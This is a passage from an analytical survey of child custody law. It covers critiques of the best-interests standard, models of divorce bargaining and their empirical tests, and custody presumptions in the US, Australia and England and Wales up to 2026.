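Critics of best interests also mean different things when they call the choice between two fit parents arbitrary. Robert Burt, whom Schneider quotes, described it as a choice between "Tweedle-Dee and Tweedle-Dum". If the parents are that similar, few people should object to a coin toss. The two homes in the example, however, differ in ways that matter, and the court has no common measure for comparing them. Elster would accept a lottery in either situation. A parent who offers something the other doesn't may reasonably feel that a coin toss ignores it, but Elster replies that a parent has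 a right to equal concern and respect, which a fair lottery satisfies, and no right to a finely tuned evaluation.

Chambers called the proposal "callous, an evasion of responsibilities both to children and to 'justice'". Elster suspects that much of this reaction comes from what he calls an addiction to reason, the tendency to keep looking for reasons when the search is no longer worthwhile. He cites an unpublished experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who offered people a choice between two apartments that differed in price and distance from campus. They could take one immediately or keep searching, at the risk of losing both. In one version, both apartments were good, but one was cheaper and the other closer. In the other version, both were fairly poor, but one was both cheaper and closer. More people kept searching in the first version, even though they already had better apartments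 to choose from. The two good apartments resemble the two homes, and a court that orders another evaluation may be making the same mistake. Unlike someone choosing an apartment, however, a judge owes the losing parent an explanation.

Elster doubts that a lottery would spare the losing parent's pride, though some people hope it would because nobody would have judged that parent the worse one. He cites Rubin and Peplau's research on the US military draft lottery, in which the losers tended to lose self-esteem even though only chance had selected them.

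A lottery could also have bad effects on families that never go to court. Elster notes that nobody has a reason to qualify for a public office that is filled by lot. By the same logic, a father who gave up his career to raise the children would have the same chance of custody as a mother who was seldom home. A weighted lottery could give him better odds. The philosopher John Broome suggested one for scarce goods, with each person's chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. Elster tentatively rejects it because someone with a strong claim could still lose to someone with a weak one and would find this monstrously unjust, an objection the father might well also raise to a coin toss.

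*Divorce Child Custody Disputes* (1987) describes a dilemma for legislators, who must choose between a discretionary standard that aims at the child's good and an automatic one that assigns custody arbitrarily. It examines automatic standards that are not arbitrary as a possible solution.

### Schneider's defence of discretion

Schneider admires Mnookin's article but doesn't think it condemns discretion. Any modern legal system must regulate the complicated behaviour of millions of people, so it needs broad rules, which are bound to be incomplete or ambiguous and to work unfairly in some cases. Legislatures ordinarily deal with this by giving judges some discretion. Schneider finds so much discretion throughout American law that he thinks there must be good reasons for it. He considers it "absurdly difficult" to write clear, just and effective rules about family life because family life is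 so personal and varied.

He also thinks the critics exaggerate how free judges are. He catalogues the usual constraints on discretion and concludes that they are numerous and effective enough to make it less menacing than it first looks. His conclusion may hold for biased or careless judges, but it is less reassuring about the two judges in the example, who were neither. A constraint might stop a judge from ignoring warmth altogether, but it won't make one conscientious judge's 0.5 match another's 0.7.

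Schneider's point about rules does apply to that example. If a statute set *w* at 0.65 for every family, different judges would reach the same result more often. But the right weight may vary from child to child. A boy who has just lost his brother may need warmth much more than a confident teenager does, and a judge with discretion can consider that. The legislature would make the decision more predictable by forbidding the judge to consider something relevant, much as earlier lawmakers did with the preference for mothers.

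Mnookin proposes a middle course, which he calls a common law for custody. Legislatures and courts would identify patterns of cases that a rule could handle well, adopt rules for those, and leave the rest to judges. The result would be a "motley mix of discretion, guidelines, and rules", which he thinks may be the best anyone can do. He finds the critics' replacements for best interests unsatisfactory, even by the critics' standards.

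If Mnookin is right that custody decisions make poor precedents, this common law will develop slowly. Courts can't learn much from earlier cases if they rarely find out how the children did. They can still agree on rules for some patterns, such as a violent parent against a safe one, but Mnookin already counted many of those cases as easy. Schneider's approach would add most if courts could also find reliable patterns in disputes between two adequate parents, but those are the cases where outcomes are hardest to predict and values hardest to agree on.

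### Mnookin's reassessment, 2014

In 2013 law professors met at Duke University to discuss the 1975 article. The programme, Duke Law School's *Symposium on Child Custody Decisionmaking* (2013), called it the "most famous article ever written on child custody regulation". Mnookin, who had not looked at it in more than twenty years, reread it and judged that both of its main claims had held up: that best interests is indeterminate, and that private disputes and child protection need different rules. He noted that none of the symposium's contributors disputed his arguments about prediction and values. This is only limited support for those arguments, since the organisers had built the event around the article's importance.

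The contributors did bring some evidence of their own. Katharine Bartlett reviewed the lists of factors that many states had added to their custody statutes, and found that they covered everything that might bear on a child's welfare and were mostly open-ended and subjective. In *Abstracts and Papers*, Duke Law School reports her conclusion that courts will keep reaching inconsistent results unless the law explicitly gives priority to past caregiving. Emery and Emery (2014), in *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?*, found that legislatures were still experimenting with definitions of best interests, and that the changes mostly reflected the conflict between fathers' and mothers' advocates.

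Courts had meanwhile come to rely on psychologists for the forecasts that Mnookin said nobody could make. He agrees with Scott and Emery that these experts lack the science to predict how a child would do in each home or to weigh one consideration against another, and that relying on them hides the standard's weakness. Scott and Emery also explain that legislatures keep the standard because hardly anyone objects to telling judges to do what is best for children, whereas a more definite rule provokes organised opposition from whichever group expects to lose.

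Mnookin also clarified that he had never meant his model to describe how judges decide. He drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Listing outcomes and multiplying them by probabilities is slow thinking. Because a judge can't carry out that calculation, Mnookin argues, the standard encourages fast thinking instead. Bartlett found that an Iowa appeals court acknowledged in 2010 that trial judges often come away from a custody dispute with a "gut feeling" that one parent is a better fit, though they may find it difficult to explain why. The feeling may be sound, but if the judge can't explain it, the losing parent has nothing to challenge on appeal.

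In 2014 Mnookin said that, for private disputes, he would vote to replace best interests with a rule dividing the child's time roughly as the parents had divided child care before they separated. He had also come to doubt one of his 1975 rules, the preference for biological parents, which he had defended as an expression of broadly shared social values. Nancy Polikoff, a law professor at the symposium, raised the case of two women who bring up a child together from birth, when only one is the biological mother and the other has not adopted the child. Both are psychological parents, so the biological mother would win under the 1975 rules. Mnookin admitted that he hadn't had such a couple in mind and was no longer sure that any shared value supported that result.

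His change of mind shows that determinate rules depend on values too. The preference for biological parents gave a clear answer in Polikoff's case only because Mnookin had already decided how much biology should count. He was sympathetic to treating the two women as equals, but he was not persuaded that the second woman should have equal standing with the biological mother if she could have married her or adopted the child and had done neither.

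## How uncertain custody law affects divorce bargaining, 1979 onwards

Mnookin's 1975 article concerned what a judge would need to know to choose between parents, but most separating parents reach their own agreement, which a court then approves. Mnookin and Kornhauser argued in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979) that each parent compares an offer with what a court would probably order. If that order is unpredictable, the uncertainty also affects settlements and may hurt one parent more than the other.

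### Settling out of court

Mnookin and the law professor Lewis Kornhauser thought that probably fewer than one in ten American divorces were contested in court. Judges were supposed to check for themselves that an agreement served the child, but they rarely looked closely. Uncontested hearings in Connecticut lasted four minutes on average, and an English study found that courts changed where the child lived in only 0.6 per cent of uncontested cases. A judge who hears no dispute learns little about the family, and the best-interests standard gives hardly any guidance on when to reject a plan that both parents accept.

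Mnookin and Kornhauser approved of this leniency. Parents usually know more about their child than a judge does, and negotiating is less likely than a trial to damage the child's relationship with either parent. They wanted courts to overrule an agreement only if it fell below the minimum standards of neglect law, which amounts to a harm threshold for reviewing settlements.

### What sets the terms

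Their model has five factors, starting with the parents' preferences. Parents differ a good deal in how much time with a child they want and what they would give up for it. A parent may love reading bedtime stories but hate shopping for school clothes. Some want more time only up to a point, and some would not go below a certain minimum for any sum. Within such limits, most parents would probably exchange a little time for money, if only because money buys the child better housing and food. Preferences can also reflect concern for the other parent or spite.

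The law gives each parent an entitlement, which is what they would get if the divorce talks failed. If a statute gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month, no mother would accept less time unless she wanted to do less child care or the father offered her something she valued more than that time.

Real entitlements are seldom so definite, so attitudes to risk matter as well. A risk-averse parent would rather have somewhat less than half the child's time for certain than toss a coin for all of it. Transaction costs, such as lawyers' fees and the distress of a trial, give both parents a reason to settle and favour whichever parent can bear them more easily. Finally, parents behave strategically by bluffing, threatening and misstating what they want, because neither knows the other's true preferences or what the court would do.

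### A bargain over custody

Suppose that only one parent can have custody and that each has a 50 per cent chance of winning it at trial. The mother values custody at 200,000 dollars and the father values it at 50,000. Leaving legal costs aside, a trial is worth 100,000 dollars to her on average and 25,000 to him. If she keeps the child and pays him *P*, she ends up with 200,000 − *P* and he ends up with *P*. Both of them prefer this to a trial if:

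25,000 < *P* < 100,000

She needn't write him a cheque. She might instead take a smaller share of the house or accept less support.

If the law gave the mother custody for certain, the father would have nothing to sell and she would pay him nothing. If it gave him custody for certain, she would have to pay him between $50,000 and $200,000 for it. The child lives with the mother in all three situations, so the rule affects only the money. But the child may still suffer, because the money comes out of her household.

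The dollar figures measure how much each parent would give up for custody, not how well the child would do. A father with more money could pay a better parent to give up custody. Mnookin and Kornhauser accept that parents make mistakes but reply that judges do too, and that if the best-interests standard is indeterminate, it is hard to know which decisions are mistakes.

Legal costs widen the range of possible deals. If a trial would cost each parent 10,000 dollars, the father will accept as little as 15,000 and the mother will pay as much as 110,000. The mother's risk aversion raises only the upper limit. If she is so afraid of losing the child that the gamble of a trial is worth just 60,000 dollars to her, she will pay up to 140,000 to avoid it, even without legal costs.

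| Each parent has a 50 per cent chance, and: | Father's minimum | Mother's maximum | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| no legal costs, neither is risk-averse | 25,000 | 100,000 | 62,500 |
| a trial costs each parent 10,000 | 15,000 | 110,000 | 62,500 |
| the mother is risk-averse | 25,000 | 140,000 | 82,500 |
| both of these apply | 15,000 | 150,000 | 82,500 |

If the parents meet halfway, equal legal costs don't change the payment, but the mother's fear of losing custody leaves her 20,000 dollars worse off. Mnookin and Kornhauser called this kind of result "peculiarly ironic and tragic", because we would expect a good parent to refuse to gamble on losing the child.

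A rule that gave each parent half the child's time would be just as neutral between the sexes but would remove the uncertainty about what a court would decide. If half the time is worth half as much to each parent, the mother could buy the father's half for between 25,000 and 100,000 dollars, however much she dislikes risk. Yet Mnookin and Kornhauser thought it would probably be disastrous for a court to impose equal time on parents who could not agree to it.

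Uncertainty also makes bluffing easier. If the mother is sure to win custody, the father can still threaten to put her through a trial, but he would spend $10,000 and lose, so she has good reason to doubt the threat. If he has an even chance of winning, she may believe it even though he doesn't want custody.

Some parents end up in court because they misjudge their chances. For example, if each is 90 per cent sure of winning, the mother might pay at most 20,000 dollars to settle, while the father would accept no less than 45,000. Legal costs of 10,000 dollars each would raise her limit to 30,000 and lower his to 35,000, but they still couldn't agree on a sum. Other couples litigate out of spite, because they can't bear to negotiate with each other, or because no compromise is possible.

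Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's proposal that courts should not enforce visits would have removed much of the room for compromise. A father might be happy for the mother to have custody as long as he sees the children every weekend and for six weeks in the summer. Under the proposal, she could promise him this, but no court would enforce the promise, and she might break it if she remarried. He might then fight for sole custody, which he doesn't want, to avoid the risk of losing the children altogether. Mnookin and Kornhauser concluded that a rule meant to protect children from later disputes could cause more disputes at the time of the divorce.

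### Whether parents trade money for custody

Mnookin and the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby later studied how couples actually settled, in the Stanford Child Custody Study, published as *Dividing the Child* (1992). According to Teitelbaum's *Divorce, Custody, Gender, and the Limits of Law* (1994), the two researchers followed about 1,100 families who had filed for divorce in two California counties in 1984 and 1985. They interviewed parents three times over roughly three years and checked the court records.

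Of the 933 cases that reached a final decree, about half were uncontested, and the parents in another 30 per cent negotiated a settlement. Most of the rest settled after mediation. Judges decided only 1.5 per cent, or about 14 cases. This fits the prediction that couples will avoid trial, though 82 per cent of mothers wanted sole custody and only 29 per cent of fathers wanted the mother to have it.

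The study found less evidence that mothers give up money in exchange for custody. Maccoby and Mnookin reasoned that if fathers were using custody threats to save money, mothers in the cases with the most legal conflict should have received less support, but they found no significant relationship between conflict and support. They suggested that California's child-support schedules and marital property rules left parents little room to bargain over money.

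Some of these parents seem to have bargained over custody itself. Those in serious disputes often settled on joint physical custody, which gives each parent periods of care. But in more than half of all the cases where joint physical custody was decreed, the children did not really divide their time between two homes and usually lived with their mother. Teitelbaum also cautions that the families' average income was about twice that of Californian families with children, so the findings are most convincing for the middle class.

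In *Lurking in the Shadow*, Altman (1995) thought the Stanford method would miss many trades. If a father threatens to sue for custody and the mother gives in before either files, the court papers show a couple who agree. A successful threat may also end a conflict quickly, so comparing high-conflict and low-conflict cases wouldn't reveal what she gave up.

Altman surveyed California family lawyers instead. They reported that in 13 per cent of their cases the other side threatened to litigate custody unless it got a good financial settlement. In a further 8.4 per cent, there was no clear threat, but clients gave up money to secure time with the child. He concluded that parents exert or feel pressure to trade money for custody in more than 20 per cent of divorces. Women were threatened more often, but many lawyers had also seen women threaten men. The lawyers who commented on what parents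 gave up said it was mainly child support. California put an explicit price on time with the child by reducing a parent's payments as that time increased.

Lawyers may misread their clients' motives, and they reported threats by the other side much more readily than threats by their own side, which they put at 2 per cent of cases. The two studies also measured different things. Parents can often feel pressure without much effect on average support payments, so both sets of findings could be right.

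California has required mediation of custody disputes since 1981. Altman thought this might discourage threats in counties where the mediator could make recommendations to the judge, but his survey showed no significant difference. Mediation is still a large part of the system. The Judicial Council of California's *2025 Child Custody Mediation Outcomes Study Quick Facts* (2025) reports that 35 courts, some with confidential mediation and some where mediators make recommendations, completed 1,239 cases in two weeks.

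### Wisconsin and Virginia

*Trading at Divorce* (Brinig and Alexeev, 1993) used divorce files from two suburban counties, one in Wisconsin and one in Virginia, to compare a predictable rule with an unpredictable one. Neither California study made this comparison. Wisconsin courts at the time presumed joint custody and an equal division of property. Outcomes in Virginia were harder to predict because judges considered marital fault and divided property according to a list of factors.

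Mothers ended up with nearly the same share of the children's time in both states, 76.6 per cent in Wisconsin and 74.8 per cent in Virginia. The Wisconsin settlements show no sign of the trade the simple model predicts, in which a mother gives up some property to get more than half the time. Mothers there who had about 90 per cent of the time received 55 per cent of the property on average, compared with 48 per cent for those who had half the time. Only 17 of the settled cases were in the equal-time group, and the median property shares of the two groups did not differ significantly.

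Brinig and Alexeev suggest that many fathers did not want their children half the time but did want them to live comfortably. A Wisconsin father who threatened to go to court risked winning more child care than he wanted, so his wife could ignore him. A Virginia father could make the same threat more safely, since a trial would probably give him generous visits, which suited him. Virginia wives who settled received about 45 per cent of the property. About 21 per cent of Virginia cases involved some litigation, compared with 9 per cent in Wisconsin.

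These differences are consistent with the idea that uncertainty weakens mothers' position. But Wisconsin also had a presumption of equal property division, which could by itself explain why wives there received more. The study had only about a hundred complete files from each county, too few to separate the effects of custody law from those of the other rules.

Parents must also know something about the law for it to influence their bargaining. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* uses interviews with a small group of recently divorced men and women to examine whether the law's influence depends on how parents frame their claims, how lawyers are involved and whom parents turn to for information.

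### Custody reform and violence in Spain

A change in custody law in only some regions makes a better test, because researchers can compare the same places before and after. Fernández Kranz, Nollenberger and Roff (2025), in *The Impact of Equal Parenting Time Laws after Divorce*, explain that a 2005 Spanish law allowed equal parenting time only if both parents agreed or the public prosecutor supported it. In practice this usually gave the mother a veto. From 2009, five of Spain's 17 regions passed laws that ended this veto. Within five years, the share of divorce rulings granting joint custody rose from 11 to 40 per cent in those regions and stayed at 9 or 10 per cent elsewhere.

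The reforms gave fathers more to bargain with, and the researchers studied how this affected violence between partners who were still together. They applied a triple-difference method to surveys of 27,757 women from 1999 to 2015. In an invented example, violence in the reform regions falls by 4 percentage points among mothers and by 1 point among women without children. The extra 3-point fall among mothers might reflect a national change in how men treat the mothers of their children, so the method subtracts the extra fall among mothers in the other regions. If that was 1 point, the estimated effect of the reform is a 2-point fall. The estimate is sound only if, without the reforms, the difference in violence between mothers and women without children would have changed in the same way in all regions.

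In the published article, *Bargaining Under Threats*, Fernández-Kranz, Nollenberger and Roff (2026) estimate that the reforms reduced partner violence by 43.3 per cent. About 6 per cent of the women surveyed reported physical, sexual or psychological abuse, so a fall of that size would be about 2.6 percentage points. Killings of women by current partners fell by 8 per cent, but killings by former partners did not fall. Such killings are rare, so this is weaker evidence than the survey.

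Fernández-Kranz and colleagues think that some men had used violence to stop their wives from leaving, and had less reason to do so once divorce no longer meant losing their children. They acknowledge that the effect could have gone the other way, because a mother who fears losing custody may find it harder to leave a violent man. Mnookin and Kornhauser had left such effects on marriage out of their model as too speculative. The Spanish reforms made custody outcomes less predictable, but they also took an entitlement away from mothers, so their results don't show the effect of uncertainty alone. If men became less violent because they had gained power in another way, the fall in violence also doesn't show that the new settlements are fair to mothers.

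The new laws ruled out joint custody where there was evidence of violence, which gave mothers a reason to report it. After the reforms, women withdrew about 5 per cent fewer complaints, and cases were 23 per cent more likely to end in dismissal or acquittal. Fernández Kranz and colleagues take this as a sign that some mothers used accusations to keep sole custody. The same pattern would appear if more women pursued true complaints that were hard to prove.

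Other research finds that divorce and custody laws also affect people's lives outside court. IZA World of Labor's *Do joint custody laws improve family well-being?* reports that joint custody reforms lowered male suicide rates by about 9 per cent in the long term and raised marriage rates, but also strengthened men's bargaining position at home and reinforced the traditional division of labour. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers found a large decline in suicide among women after American reforms made divorce itself easier.

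## Rules proposed in place of best interests in custody law, 1981 to 2026

Under a presumption, parents know what a court will normally order, which should leave less room for threats and gambles when they negotiate a divorce. Since 1981 American states have tried presumptions favouring the parent who did most of the child care, joint custody, a schedule that copies the parents' past division of care, or equal time. West Virginia has had three of these in turn. Australia adopted a milder presumption and later repealed it, and England and Wales are repealing theirs.

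An invented family makes the rules easier to compare. A couple separate when their daughter is six. The mother has done 70 per cent of the child care overall. She did 90 per cent for the first three years, when she was at home, and half after she went back to work. Both parents are fit, they live ten minutes apart, and each wants the girl to live mainly with them.

### The primary caretaker presumption

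West Virginia's courts preferred mothers of young children until 1980, when the legislature made custody law neutral between the sexes. In *Garska v. McCoy* (1981), the state's supreme court had to work out what a neutral rule would be. Gwendolyn McCoy, a teenager, was raising a baby whose father, Michael Garska, had hardly seen him. The trial judge awarded custody to Garska, partly because he was better educated, had more money and spoke better English. The supreme court reversed and held that a young child should go to the *primary caretaker*, if that parent is fit.

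To identify the primary caretaker, the court listed ten kinds of work, including cooking the child's meals, bathing and dressing the child, buying and washing clothes, taking the child to the doctor, finding babysitters and getting up with the child at night. A judge asks which parent did most of this work. If the parents shared it equally, no presumption arises and the judge applies the best-interests standard.

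Under the primary caretaker presumption, the mother in the invented family would probably win custody. The father would visit, perhaps for two nights in every fourteen, though the presumption doesn't set a schedule. He could argue that there is no primary caretaker because he has done half the work for three years. The court's list of caretaking tasks includes no rule for how far back to look or how to weigh a hundred baths against one night in hospital.

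The father could also argue that the mother is unfit. In *David M. v. Margaret M.* (1989), the West Virginia court explained that a fit parent feeds, clothes, houses and supervises the child adequately and avoids abuse and extreme discipline. This is close to a harm threshold, because the father must show that the mother falls below a minimum, not just that he would be the better parent. But the court added that a fit parent refrains from immoral behaviour in circumstances that would affect the child, so a judge still had to decide what was immoral and whether it had affected the child.

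Older children were another exception. *Determining "Best Interests" of the Child in Divorce Custody Disputes*, a law review note from 1984, quotes the passage in *Garska* that lets a judge give a child under fourteen to the other parent if the child is old enough to have an opinion and has a "justified desire" to live there. The note argues that the presumption still gave too little weight to mature children, although a sensitive judge could use the exception to help them. The judge has to decide whether the child's desire is justified, which is much the same as deciding what would be good for the child.

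Minnesota's supreme court adopted a similar preference in *Pikula v. Pikula* (1985), for children too young to say which parent they wanted. The preference lasted about four years. Critics complained that it brought back the old preference for mothers under a neutral name, and the legislature responded with the ban on single-factor decisions that Scott and Emery cite. The legislature also told judges not to treat past care as a presumption, so it remained a factor with no fixed weight.

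The complaint that the rule favors mothers is partly right about its results, since mothers did most of the child care in most families. But unlike the old preference for mothers, the rule treats a father who did that work exactly as it treats a mother who did.

### Joint custody presumptions

Parents can have joint legal custody without joint physical custody. They then share major decisions, such as the choice of school, wherever the child lives. A 1979 California law presumed that joint custody was best if both parents agreed to it. In the 1980s, Idaho and New Mexico extended the presumption to cases where one parent objected.

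Vermont's supreme court, by contrast, had presumed in *Lumbra v. Lumbra* (1978) that joint custody was against a child's interests. By 1984, the note on best interests could list American presumptions for joint custody, against joint custody and for the primary caretaker. Each presumption made some results more predictable, but they plainly didn't rest on a common view of what children need.

A joint custody presumption requires few facts about the past. The judge mainly asks whether the parents can cooperate and whether there has been violence. Under the presumption, the six-year-old's parents will probably share decisions about her schooling and health, but it does not settle where she will sleep. New Mexico's statute expressly provides that joint custody does not imply an equal division of time, so a court could give the mother seven nights in fourteen, or ten, or twelve. The parents already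 agree that both should stay involved. They disagree about the nights, which the judge must still divide under the best-interests standard.

The cooperation exception is also difficult to apply, because parents who go to trial have usually failed to cooperate. A judge who takes the exception seriously will apply it to many of the families the presumption was meant to help, while ignoring it will require hostile parents to negotiate even routine decisions, such as dentist's appointments.

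### The approximation rule

Elizabeth Scott, a law professor, proposed in 1992 that courts divide the child's time between the parents roughly as the parents had divided the child care. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model laws, recommended this *approximation rule* in 2002. West Virginia had already enacted a draft of the rule, which replaced the state's primary caretaker presumption from 2000. Mnookin said in 2014 that he would vote for the approximation rule.

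The rule gives the mother about 14*m* of every 14 nights, where *m* is her share of past care. In the invented family, *m* is 0.7, so she gets 9.8 nights, rounded to 10, and the father gets 4. He does better than he would as a visiting parent under *Garska*, and both parents keep time with the child.

Compared with the *Garska* rule, Scott's approximation rule lowers the stakes of disputed evidence when the parents shared care almost equally, but raises them when one parent did much more. Suppose the mother says she did 80 per cent of the care and the father says she did 60. Under *Garska* the difference hardly matters, because she is the primary caretaker on either account. Under approximation it decides whether she gets 11.2 nights a fortnight or 8.4, a difference of nearly three nights. If the parents instead dispute whether she did 45 per cent or 55, the difference is only 1.4 nights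 under approximation, but it could decide who gets custody under *Garska*.

The judge must also choose the period over which to measure care. Averaged over the girl's whole life, her mother's share is 70 per cent, but over the last three years it is 50 per cent, which would give each parent seven nights. Both figures measure care before the separation, as the rule requires. A judge who thinks the early years formed the girl's closest bond will prefer the lifetime figure, and one who wants to disturb her present routine as little as possible will prefer the recent one.

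The Institute allowed courts to depart from the formula to keep siblings together, to respect an older child's firm and reasonable preference, or to avoid an extremely impractical schedule. A court may also depart from it if following it would harm the child because the parents differ grossly in their ability to care for her or in the quality of her attachment to them. Requiring a gross difference should stop judges from adjusting the schedule whenever one parent seems a little warmer, though Waters and Noyes doubted that anyone could reliably compare two attachments. Courts must protect children from abuse regardless of the formula. If there is no clear history of care, as with a newborn, the court falls back on best interests but should still give priority to whatever past care there was.

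According to Duke Law School's summary, Katharine Bartlett defends the rule because past care is the factor most likely to match both the parents' expectations and the child's future well-being. The claim about expectations is fairly safe, but the one about well-being is weaker. Parents often divide the work to suit a shared household, so the rule may copy an arrangement that neither can keep up after divorce. For example, a father who worked sixty hours a week so that his wife could stay at home may cut his hours, while she may have to take a full-time job.

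Few legislatures followed West Virginia, but the idea spread in a weaker form. Bartlett found that more states now require judges to consider past care when they first award custody and when a parent wants to move away with the child. Courts are also more willing to grant time with a child to people who are not legal parents but have raised the child day to day.

### Equal time since 2018

Kentucky passed a law in 2018 that presumes joint custody and equal parenting time are best for the child. Arkansas followed in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Florida and Missouri in 2023. Most other states still use a list of factors.

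An equal-time rule needs less evidence than any of the others because it ignores what each parent has done. The girl spends seven nights with each parent unless one of them shows a reason against it. Kentucky's presumption of equal time doesn't apply if there is a domestic violence order against a parent. Otherwise, a parent can rebut it by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that a different schedule is more likely than not to be better for the child. If a parent succeeds, the court must give each parent as much time as the child's welfare allows.

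Allowing a parent to rebut the presumption restores some of the judge's discretion, and may restore all of it. Suppose the mother asks for ten nights, and the judge puts the probability that ten would be better for the girl than seven at *p*. In Kentucky, the mother wins if *p* is more than one half. A judge who had no presumption to apply and wanted to do what was best would also choose ten nights if *p* was more than one half, so the presumption makes no difference to the result if the judge has a view.

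The presumption does make a difference when the judge can't tell which schedule is better. Under plain best interests, the judge still has to decide for one side and may do so on a hunch. Under the presumption, the mother has failed to prove her case, so the girl's time is divided equally. This deals directly with indeterminacy, but only for judges who will admit that they don't know. Arkansas requires stronger proof, by "clear and convincing" evidence. If that means a *p* of about 0.75, judges will sometimes have to order equal time even though they think another schedule would probably be better.

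The invented family fares very differently under the American rules:

| Rule | Main facts the court needs | Nights with the mother, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Anything relevant to the child's welfare | Not fixed |
| Primary caretaker | Who did most of the care, and whether that parent is fit | Most of them, perhaps 12 |
| Joint custody | Whether the parents can share decisions safely | Not fixed |
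| Approximation | Each parent's share of past care | 10 |
| Equal time | Whether there is a good reason for another schedule | 7 |

If the family had lived in West Virginia, the outcome would have depended more on the date of the divorce than on anything about the girl. The mother would have had a strong claim in 1979 because she was the mother, and in 1990 because she did most of the child care. She could have expected ten nights in 2010 and seven in 2023. If the father had done 70 per cent of the care instead, he would probably have lost in 1979, won in 1990 and had ten nights in 2010. In 2023 he too could have expected seven, unless he could use his extra care to rebut the presumption of equal time.

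These rules are all reasonably predictable, so a legislature has to choose among them on other grounds. One that picks approximation over equal time has decided that continuity of care matters more than treating the parents alike. It still has to answer Mnookin's question about values, but it does so once, in public, and voters can object.

### Australia: a presumption adopted in 2006 and repealed from 2024

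Australia's 2006 reform created a presumption of *equal shared parental responsibility*, which covered long-term decisions, such as education and religion, rather than where the child slept. But if a court ordered equal shared responsibility, it had to consider equal time with each parent or, if that was unsuitable, "substantial and significant" time. The presumption didn't apply if there were reasonable grounds to believe a parent had been violent or abusive.

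The parents in the invented family would share decisions, and the judge would have to consider giving them seven nights each. The judge could still reject that arrangement as impractical or not in the girl's interests. Many separated parents nevertheless thought the law gave them a right to half the time, an easy mistake because the presumption had "equal" in its name. A mother who believes the court will order equal time may concede it in negotiations, even if the statute doesn't require it.

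The same reform required most parents to try mediation before going to court. Bruce Smyth and two colleagues reported a spike in high-conflict cases soon after the reform took effect. Later, shared-time parenting declined slightly and became more common among cooperative parents than among those in high conflict. Because the presumption and the mediation requirement began at the same time nationwide, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the presumption.

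Australia's Parliament repealed the presumption, along with the duty to consider equal time, in a 2023 Act that took effect in May 2024. Judges now consider the child's safety, views and needs, each carer's ability to meet those needs, the benefit of the child's relationships where they are safe, and anything else relevant. The Act sets no starting point for dividing the child's time. The list is shorter than the one it replaced, but "anything else relevant" leaves it as open-ended as Section 402.

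### England and Wales: a repeal that was not yet law

The English presumption was weaker still. Under its first version, according to UK Parliament's *family justice*, both parents' involvement in a child's life was presumed to further the child's welfare unless the contrary was shown. Some peers worried that parents would read this as a promise about time with the child. Parallel Parliament's *Children and Families Bill Debate* (2013) records that Baroness Butler-Sloss moved an amendment stating that involvement did not mean "any particular division of a child's time". She still thought the presumption unfortunate, but had not tried to remove it. The final Act defined involvement as involvement of some kind, direct or indirect, but not any particular division of the child's time.

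The presumption is almost no help to the invented family. The mother isn't trying to cut the father out, and a court could satisfy the presumption with seven nights a fortnight or with a monthly letter. It mattered only if one parent wanted the other to have no part in the child's life. Even then, it did not apply if there was evidence that any form of involvement by the other parent would put the child at risk of harm.

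Critics thought the presumption of parental involvement still did harm. The Harm Report, an official study published in June 2020, found that it contributed to a "pro-contact culture" in the family courts, with a risk of unsafe arrangements. The government announced a review at the time and published it in October 2025, along with its decision to repeal the presumption. According to the Transparency Project's *the repeal of the presumption of involvement of both parents* (2026), the review found that the presumption had contributed to a perception of such a culture, even though it was meant to apply only when contact was safe.

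The repeal, in clause 17 of the Courts and Tribunals Bill, would return courts to the ordinary best-interests standard. The Ministry of Justice's *Government moves to protect children from abusive parents* explains that judges will no longer assume that a parent's involvement is in the child's interests, and will instead make an "open-minded inquiry" into what is best for the child. They could order supervised visits, allow only written contact, or stop contact altogether.

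The government dedicated the repeal to Claire Throssell, whose abusive former husband killed their sons, Jack and Paul, in October 2014 during contact that a family court had allowed despite her pleas and theirs. Her case is a terrible example of the harm unsafe contact can do, but the statutory presumption can't explain the court's decision. Pink Tape's *Presumption displaced* (2014) reproduces the official notice that the presumption would come into force on 22 October 2014 and would not apply to cases already under way. If judges were too ready to order contact, they already were before the presumption took effect.

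This suggests that repeal alone won't make children much safer, but also won't do much to separate good parents from their children. Jake Mitchell, a family lawyer quoted by Today's Family Lawyer, called the repeal "a dangerous red herring". He said that courts don't order contact simply because of the presumption, and that an existing practice direction already forbids contact in abuse cases unless it is safe. He also feared that parents would now have to justify being in their children's lives. That fear is hard to reconcile with his first point, because if the presumption rarely affected the outcome, removing it shouldn't add much of a burden.

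The Transparency Project's *Repeal of the presumption of parental involvement* (2026) predicts no dramatic change, because courts have cited the presumption less often since 2020. But a more thorough inquiry would need money. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 17* (2026) records that when a Commons committee debated the repeal clause in April 2026, the Liberal Democrat Jessica Brown-Fuller proposed that ministers report on the resources the repeal would require, including legal aid.

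Only the Commons had passed the bill, on 13 October 2026, although publicity that month treated the repeal as something Parliament had done. The Opposition had earlier indicated that it would not oppose clause 17 but tabled a late amendment to remove it, and one Conservative MP told the House that the clause would increase the state's power "to erase one parent from a child's life". UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) shows the bill still at report stage in the Lords on 1 December, without a third reading there or Royal Assent. The presumption was therefore still part of the Children Act at that point, and the repeal had no start date.

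### Typical families and unusual ones

Defenders of rules can cite the trial judge in *Garska*, who thought he was serving the baby's interests by choosing the parent with the better education and English. The 1984 note observes that judges mostly come from one socio-economic group, and that their unspoken convictions sometimes shape a decision even when they try to be fair. A rule based on facts such as who cooked the meals leaves less room for such convictions. It also lets parents predict the result without paying for a trial, and spares the child the months of fighting that worried Elster. If nobody can identify the best placement in most contested cases, ignoring some of the evidence sacrifices less than it seems to.

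A rule fits some families badly. Suppose it gives the right result for 80 families in every 100 and the wrong one for the other 20, whose circumstances are unusual. A judge with full discretion can try to spot the unusual families, but will make mistakes. If the judge recognises 12 of the 20 and wrongly treats 16 of the ordinary families as unusual, the judge decides 76 cases correctly (12 unusual and 64 ordinary), four fewer than the rule.

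By that count the rule is better. But all 20 of its mistakes are about unusual children, and the judge is wrong about only 8 of those children. If a mistake about an unusual child does three times as much damage as one about an ordinary child, the rule does 60 units of damage and the judge 40. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why supporters of rules need to show that judges are bad at spotting exceptions, while supporters of discretion need to show that missing an exception is especially harmful.

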